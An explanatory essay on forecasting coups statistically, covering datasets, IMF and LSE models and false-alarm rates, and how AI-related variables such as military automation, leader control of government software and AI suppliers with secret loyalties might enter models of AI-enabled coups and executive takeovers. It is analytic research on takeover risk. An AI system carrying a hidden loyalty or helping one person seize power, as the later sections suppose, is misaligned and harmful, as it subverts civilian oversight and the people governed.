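Splitting the data by month also makes coups look even rarer. *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* (Beger, Dorff and Ward, 2014) forecasts cases in which a leader loses power in breach of a country's laws and conventions. Its monthly data cover up to 168 countries from March 2001 to March 2014, or as many as 26,000 country-months. Only 45 of these changes happened in that time, about one for every 590 country-months.

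Because coup attempts are rare, a useless model can look accurate. If three countries out of 150 have a coup attempt each year, a model that never predicts one is right 98 percent of the time. Forecasters therefore often report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen case with a coup than to a randomly chosen case without one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

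With few coups and dozens of predictors, a model can also fit coincidences. The best protection is to test it on years later than those it was trained on. Setting aside random rows of data is a weaker test, because a country's figures for 2005 are nearly the same as its figures for 2006, so a model trained on one year can easily predict the other.

### Which events count

A forecast also depends on which list of coups the forecaster uses. Many use Powell and Thyne's, which covers attempts by people inside the state to remove the chief executive. The Cline Center at the University of Illinois uses a broader definition. It counts 472 successful coups and 408 failed attempts since 1945, and it also lists conspiracies stopped before the plotters acted.

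*It Was an Attempted Auto-Coup* (Cline Center, 2022), about the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, explains the Center's rules for classifying coups. An event needs an organised group, a target with real control over national policy, a credible threat to that target's power and illegal or irregular means. The target can be a legislature as well as a president. The Center classifies the Capitol attack as both an attempted "auto-coup" by President Trump and an attempted "dissident coup" by organised groups among the attackers.

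| Event | Powell and Thyne | Cline Center |
|---|---|---|
| Officers try to remove a president | Counts | Counts |
| Police arrest plotters before they act | Does not count | Counts as a conspiracy |
| A president illegally takes over the legislature's powers | Does not count | Counts as an auto-coup |
| Business leaders outside the state try to seize the government | Does not count | Can count as a dissident coup |

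The last row matters for AI because the Cline Center's definition of dissidents includes business owners. A seizure of power by the leaders of an AI company could therefore appear in its data but not in Powell and Thyne's.

Both lists change as researchers find or reconsider cases. The Cline Center listed 975 events in December 2022 and has since added 186. According to its version history, at least 113 of these came from re-examining other scholars' lists, including 66 events that Powell and Thyne had discarded. It also reclassified a December 2022 case in Brazil from an attempted coup to a conspiracy. A model can therefore appear to improve or get worse just because a list was revised.

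CoupCast was a public coup forecast, updated monthly. Curtis Bell developed it at One Earth Future, a non-profit whose director later doubted that the forecasts could influence policy. The original series of estimates ends in August 2021, before eight of the twelve successful coups since 2020. CoupCast moved to the University of Central Florida in December 2021, and Jonathan Powell now directs it. His team planned to relaunch it in spring 2025.

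### The IMF's model

*Political Fragility: Coups d'État and Their Drivers* (Cebotari et al., 2024) describes the IMF's own model in more detail. The model used data on 192 countries from 1970 to 2019, a period in which Powell and Thyne list 293 coups and attempts. For each country-year, it used 55 predictors from the year before.

A random forest, which combines many decision trees, worked best. A decision tree splits the data with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether growth was below 2 percent or whether the country had a coup in the past ten years. Each path ends in a group of similar cases, and the share of those cases that had coups is the estimated risk. Because a single tree can fit the past too closely, Cebotari and colleagues averaged 1,000 trees, each built from a random sample of the cases with a random choice of predictors at each split.

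To find out which predictors mattered, they used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff fairly among players. Here the payoff is the gap between a country's predicted risk and the average, and the players are the predictors. The table gives some of the results for the whole period.

| Predictor | When the predicted risk is higher |
|---|---|
| Age of the population | More than about 95 percent of people are under 65 |
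| Time since the last coup | Less than about 23 years |
| Income per person, adjusted for prices | Below about $2,500 |
| Economic growth | Below about 2 to 4 percent |
| Number of past coups | Three or more |
| Size of the armed forces | Large relative to the labour force |

These predictors are not necessarily causes. A young population, for instance, often goes with poverty and weak public services. Predicted risk stops falling once income passes a threshold of only $2,500, so income does little to help the model distinguish a middle-income country from a rich one.

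The predictors also interact. A recession raised the predicted risk much more in countries that were poor, unequal or badly governed, while such shocks hardly changed it in countries with strong institutions and economies. If AI acted like another economic or political shock, this would support the view that fragile states face the risk first. But if AI removed soldiers' ability to refuse orders, which a recession doesn't do, a country's stability during past recessions would be a poor guide to its risk of an AI-enabled coup.

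Cebotari and colleagues tested the model on 2020 to 2022, years it had not used, with an AUC of 0.878. Nine of the ten countries that had coups were among the 25 it rated most at risk, and the tenth was Myanmar. A random list of 25 countries would have included one or two of the ten. But 16 of the 25 had no coup between the start of 2020 and September 2023. The model was better at identifying countries with lasting weaknesses than at predicting when one of them would have a coup.

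In *State Fragility* (2025), Cebotari and colleagues reused this model instead of fitting a new one. They updated the list of coups to 2024, for a total of 493 since 1950, and fitted a separate machine-learning model to severe recessions. The paper repeats the earlier accuracy figure, so it doesn't count as a second successful test. It also withholds the IMF's coup risk forecasts because they are politically sensitive, so outsiders cannot check whether the model showed elevated risk in Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau before their coups in late 2025.

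### The London School of Economics model

In *Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?*, four master's students at the London School of Economics describe models tested on 150 countries between 1980 and 2024. The strongest predictor was the military's influence in government, which was more than six times as important as the next strongest. A coup in the past five years was associated with a predicted risk about 10 percentage points higher. Growth, inflation and poverty were weak predictors on their own.

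The two projects' findings about the economy differ partly because they used different variables. The IMF's list covers the size and budget of the armed forces but has no direct measure of their political influence. When predictors overlap and a model leaves one out, the others tend to get more weight. Military influence may also be partly a result of earlier coups, since soldiers who have seized power usually keep some of it. It would then be a good predictor of further coups but wouldn't explain why the first ones happened.

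Surprisingly, the LSE project predicted a higher risk for countries whose courts put stronger limits on the executive. The students suggest that rulers in some countries use the courts as a weapon. Another possibility is that strong courts give a president a reason to attack them. The project used the Cline Center's data, which would record such an attack as an auto-coup.

The students also compare each country's risk with its own past. Haiti's 2024 score was about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which they call relatively low, but it was 1.57 standard deviations above Haiti's average. They report that a coup followed within weeks. A yearly risk of 30 percent would be many times the world average, so these scores are probably not literal probabilities. The 10 points added by a recent coup may not be either. Whether Haiti had a coup depends on the definition. Armed gangs outside the state forced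 out its prime minister that year, and Cebotari and colleagues, who use Powell and Thyne's data, do not list Haiti among the countries with coups since 2020.

The LSE models gave no warning of the attack on the US Capitol in 2021 or the riots in Brazil's capital in January 2023. The students say that models built on conditions such as military influence and regime type cannot detect crises that grow out of political rhetoric or the erosion of electoral norms. Neither country is on the IMF's list of recent coups, so a model of ordinary coups could miss both events and still work as intended. But people who worry about AI in established democracies most want to predict events like these.

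### Why most warnings are false alarms

Even a good model of ordinary coups would mostly flag countries that then had no coup attempt. Suppose that three of 150 countries have an attempt in a year, and that a model flags 80 percent of those countries and 10 percent of the rest. On average, it would flag 2.4 countries with an attempt and 14.7 without one, so only about one in seven of the flagged countries would have an attempt.

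A forecaster who raises the level of risk that triggers a warning will get fewer false alarms but miss more coups. The other rows in this table use invented error rates to illustrate this trade-off.

| Level that triggers a warning | Attempts caught | Quiet countries cleared | Warnings a year | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 75% | 39.6 | 1 in 14 |
| Medium | 80% | 90% | 17.1 | 1 in 7 |
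| High | 50% | 98% | 4.4 | 1 in 3 |

The best threshold for issuing a warning depends on what people do with it. A false alarm does little harm if an embassy only reviews its evacuation plan, but much more if a donor cuts off aid or a president arrests his generals.

Warnings about old democracies would be far less reliable. If there were 30 of them, each with a yearly coup risk of 1 in 1,000, the medium setting would flag about three a year, and only about one warning in 126 would be right. Any model that added AI would have this problem in the countries where AI's effect is supposed to be most surprising.

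Forecasters can avoid some of this by publishing probabilities instead of warnings. Beger and Ward's *Where are coups most likely to occur in 2017?* ranked Burundi highest, with a 12 percent chance of a coup attempt. Turkey's chance was 10 percent, made up of 4 percent for a successful coup and 6 percent for a failed one. Beger and Ward explain that ten countries with a 10 percent risk each should have one attempt between them on average. If the risks are independent, there is a 35 percent chance (0.9¹⁰) that none of the ten has one. Testing whether the probabilities are accurate therefore takes many forecasts over several years.

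### How AI could enter a model

The closest thing to AI in these models is ordinary digital technology. Predictive Heuristics includes mobile phones per person and the share of people who use the internet. To add AI properly, a forecaster would need variables that track what work AI takes over and who controls the AI. The table lists four proposed variables, and its last two columns are judgements.

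| Variable | What to measure | Effect on a coup by officers | Effect on a takeover by a leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military automation | Share of combat units that can act without soldiers' cooperation | Raises the risk if a few officers control the machines | Raises the risk if they answer to the leader personally |
| Government adoption | Share of important decisions that software carries out without an official's approval | Small in most cases | Raises the risk if the leader can change the software's instructions |
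| Access to frontier AI | Gap between the best system one group can use and the best its opponents can use | Raises the risk if plotters are ahead | Raises the risk if the leader is ahead |
| Number of suppliers | Independent companies whose systems the state uses | More suppliers make a secret loyalty harder to spread | Helps less, since a leader may need only one willing supplier |

These effects would depend on civilian control. An automated army might add little risk if it answers to several independent authorities, but a great deal if one person commands it. To represent this, a model needs an interaction term, which lets the effect of one variable depend on another.

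Suppose, for illustration, that automation multiplies the odds of a seizure of power by e^(3A(1 − L)), where A is the share of the army that is automated and L is the strength of legal control over the machines, from 0 to 1. The 3 is invented, and nobody has the data to estimate the real value. If half the army is automated, the odds rise by 16 percent under strong legal control (L = 0.9) and more than triple under weak legal control (L = 0.2). A starting risk of 0.5 percent a year would rise to about 0.6 percent with strong control and 1.6 percent with weak control.

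The split-population models that Beger, Dorff and Ward used suggest another way to add AI to a forecast. These models estimate both whether a country is at risk at a given time and, if it is, how soon the event might come. AI might make a coup somewhat more likely in countries already at risk, but it might move an old democracy from the safe group into the at-risk group. If so, multiplying that country's tiny past risk by a modest factor would miss most of the change.

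### Why past data cannot supply the numbers

A model estimates the effect of a variable by comparing cases where it was high with cases where it was low. No country had a largely automated army in the years these models cover, so a variable for military automation would be almost all zeros, with no high values to compare.

A random forest would have particular trouble with this because its predictions are averages of past cases, so it cannot extrapolate beyond them. If the most automated army in its data were 5 percent automated, automation would have the same effect on the model's prediction for an army that was 60 percent automated as for one that was 5 percent automated.

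Forecasters also have no AI-enabled coups to learn from. Suppose ten countries automated heavily and none had a coup in five years. Those 50 country-years would still be compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a yearly coup risk of almost 6 percent per country, which is higher than the world average.

Data on early adopters could mislead, because rich countries tend to adopt AI first and seldom have coups. A model that did not fully account for wealth might wrongly suggest that AI prevents coups, or that mobile phones do. Armies keep many details of their systems secret. Measures of "AI adoption" in 2022 also mostly counted tools far weaker than those of 2026, so an effect estimated from the earlier years might not hold for the later ones.

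### Experts, scenarios and explicit assumptions

Without usable data, a forecaster has to get the missing numbers from somewhere else.

| Method | What it is good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expert judgement | Using knowledge that no dataset contains | Few people know both coups and AI well, and nobody can yet check their answers |
| Scenarios | Finding the steps a seizure would need and the people who could stop it | Vivid detail makes a story feel likely |
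| Explicit assumptions | Showing how the answer changes with each input | Precise results can hide invented inputs |

Experts can answer narrow questions better than broad ones. To estimate how likely an AI-enabled coup is, they have to guess about technology, politics and military law all at once. They can more easily judge how much the risk would rise if a third of a country's combat units took orders directly from the president's office. Forecasters can also ask the same experts about nearer events, such as whether an army will deploy a certain kind of autonomous weapon by a certain date. A good record on such questions would be some reason, though not a strong one, to trust their other answers.

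Scenarios are better for working out what to ask. A scenario in which a president takes control of an automated garrison, for example, raises the question of who could switch it off. But each added step makes a scenario less likely, however convincing it sounds. A five-step scenario in which each step has a 70 percent chance of following from the one before has a 17 percent chance of happening.

A forecaster who makes the assumptions explicit picks a range for each unknown and calculates the results. If a country's starting risk is 0.5 percent and AI could multiply it by anything from 1 to 20, the result lies between 0.5 and 10 percent, which is too wide a range to be a useful forecast. The forecaster can still use the calculation to find the assumption that matters most, and critics can put in their own numbers. A sensible forecaster would use scenarios to choose the variables, ask experts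 for ranges and then publish the whole calculation.

### How large AI's effect would have to be

Explicit assumptions can also help identify where the danger comes first. The forecaster works out how large AI's effect would have to be to change the ranking, and readers can then judge whether an effect that large is plausible.

Svolik's yearly rates, for example, are 1 in 33 for new democracies and 1 in 200 for older ones, so the risk in new democracies is about six times as high. AI would make the two risks equal only if it multiplied the risk in older democracies by about six times as much as in new ones. If it doubled the risk in new democracies, it would have to raise the risk in older ones about twelvefold.

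The required effect is much larger for a country that starts out safer. The last row below uses Treisman's second-lowest estimate for the United States, which measures the failure of democracy, not just coups.

| Starting yearly risk in the older democracy | Multiplier needed if AI leaves the new democracy's risk unchanged | If AI raises it by half | If AI doubles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
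| 1 in 1,000 | 30 | 45 | 61 |
| 1 in 2,500 | 76 | 114 | 152 |

Davidson's 10 percent estimate for the United States works out to about 0.5 percentage points a year over twenty years. Adding that to a starting annual risk of 1 in 2,500 would raise the risk more than thirteenfold, but it would still be less than a fifth of the risk in a new democracy.

These multipliers compare one country with another, but where the first case is likely to occur also depends on how many countries are in each group. With 40 new democracies and 80 older ones, the new group would have about 1.2 events a year and the older group 0.4. The two groups would then be equally likely to produce the next case if AI multiplied risk in the older group by only about three times as much as in the new group.

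AI may add to coup risk rather than multiply it. If AI opens a new route to power, it might add a similar amount of risk everywhere that route exists, whatever the country's history. An older democracy with a risk of 1 in 200 would need about 2.5 percentage points of added risk to match a new one at 1 in 33. Whether AI multiplies existing risks or adds a new one is therefore among the most important assumptions in any such model, and it cannot be determined from past coups.

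### Why executive takeovers need their own model

All these calculations become misleading if "coup" covers both military coups, in which officers overthrow a leader, and executive takeovers, in which a leader overthrows the constitution. Some predictors lower the risk of one and raise the risk of the other. Suppose that firm civilian control of the army cuts the yearly risk of a military coup from 2 to 1 percent, but raises the risk of an executive takeover from 1 to 2 percent because soldiers obey the president in everything. The total is about 3 percent either way. In a model that combined the two, civilian control would appear to make no difference, even though it had changed who was likely to seize power.

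Svolik found that a democracy's age lowers its risk of a coup but not its risk of a takeover by its own president. A single model of both risks might therefore underestimate the risk of a presidential takeover in an old democracy.

The military still matters in a takeover, but its role is different. Goetze and colleagues compared the storming of the US Capitol, which they consider an attempted self-coup, with self-coups by other leaders. They found that the successful ones had the military's backing and the failed ones did not. A model of takeovers should therefore estimate whether the armed forces would support an illegal order from the leader, rather than whether they would act against him, as a model of coups does.

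Data on takeovers are sparser and less consistent. In *Power Grabs from the Top*, Goldsmith (2024) drew on eight international datasets and found large discrepancies between them. He verified 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022, less than a third of the number of coups and attempts on Powell and Thyne's list. His count covers only rapid, illegal power grabs, so it leaves out leaders who gradually remove checks on their power.

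Gradual takeovers have no obvious date to predict, so a forecaster could instead predict a large fall in a measure such as V-Dem's score for how far the legislature constrains the executive. This would catch gradual takeovers while they were under way, but would also flag many declines that later stopped or reversed.

A coup can also cut a possible takeover short. In Egypt, President Mohamed Morsi gave himself broad powers by decree after his election in 2012 and replaced important generals and judges. The army removed him in July 2013. As Svolik points out, nobody will know whether Morsi would have allowed a competitive election at the end of his term. Statisticians call these competing risks, because one event prevents them from observing the other. A forecaster can estimate the two risks separately and, when both are small, add them to approximate the total. AI that protected a leader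 from his officers would lower the risk of a coup, but by removing the people who might have stopped him, it could raise the risk of a takeover.
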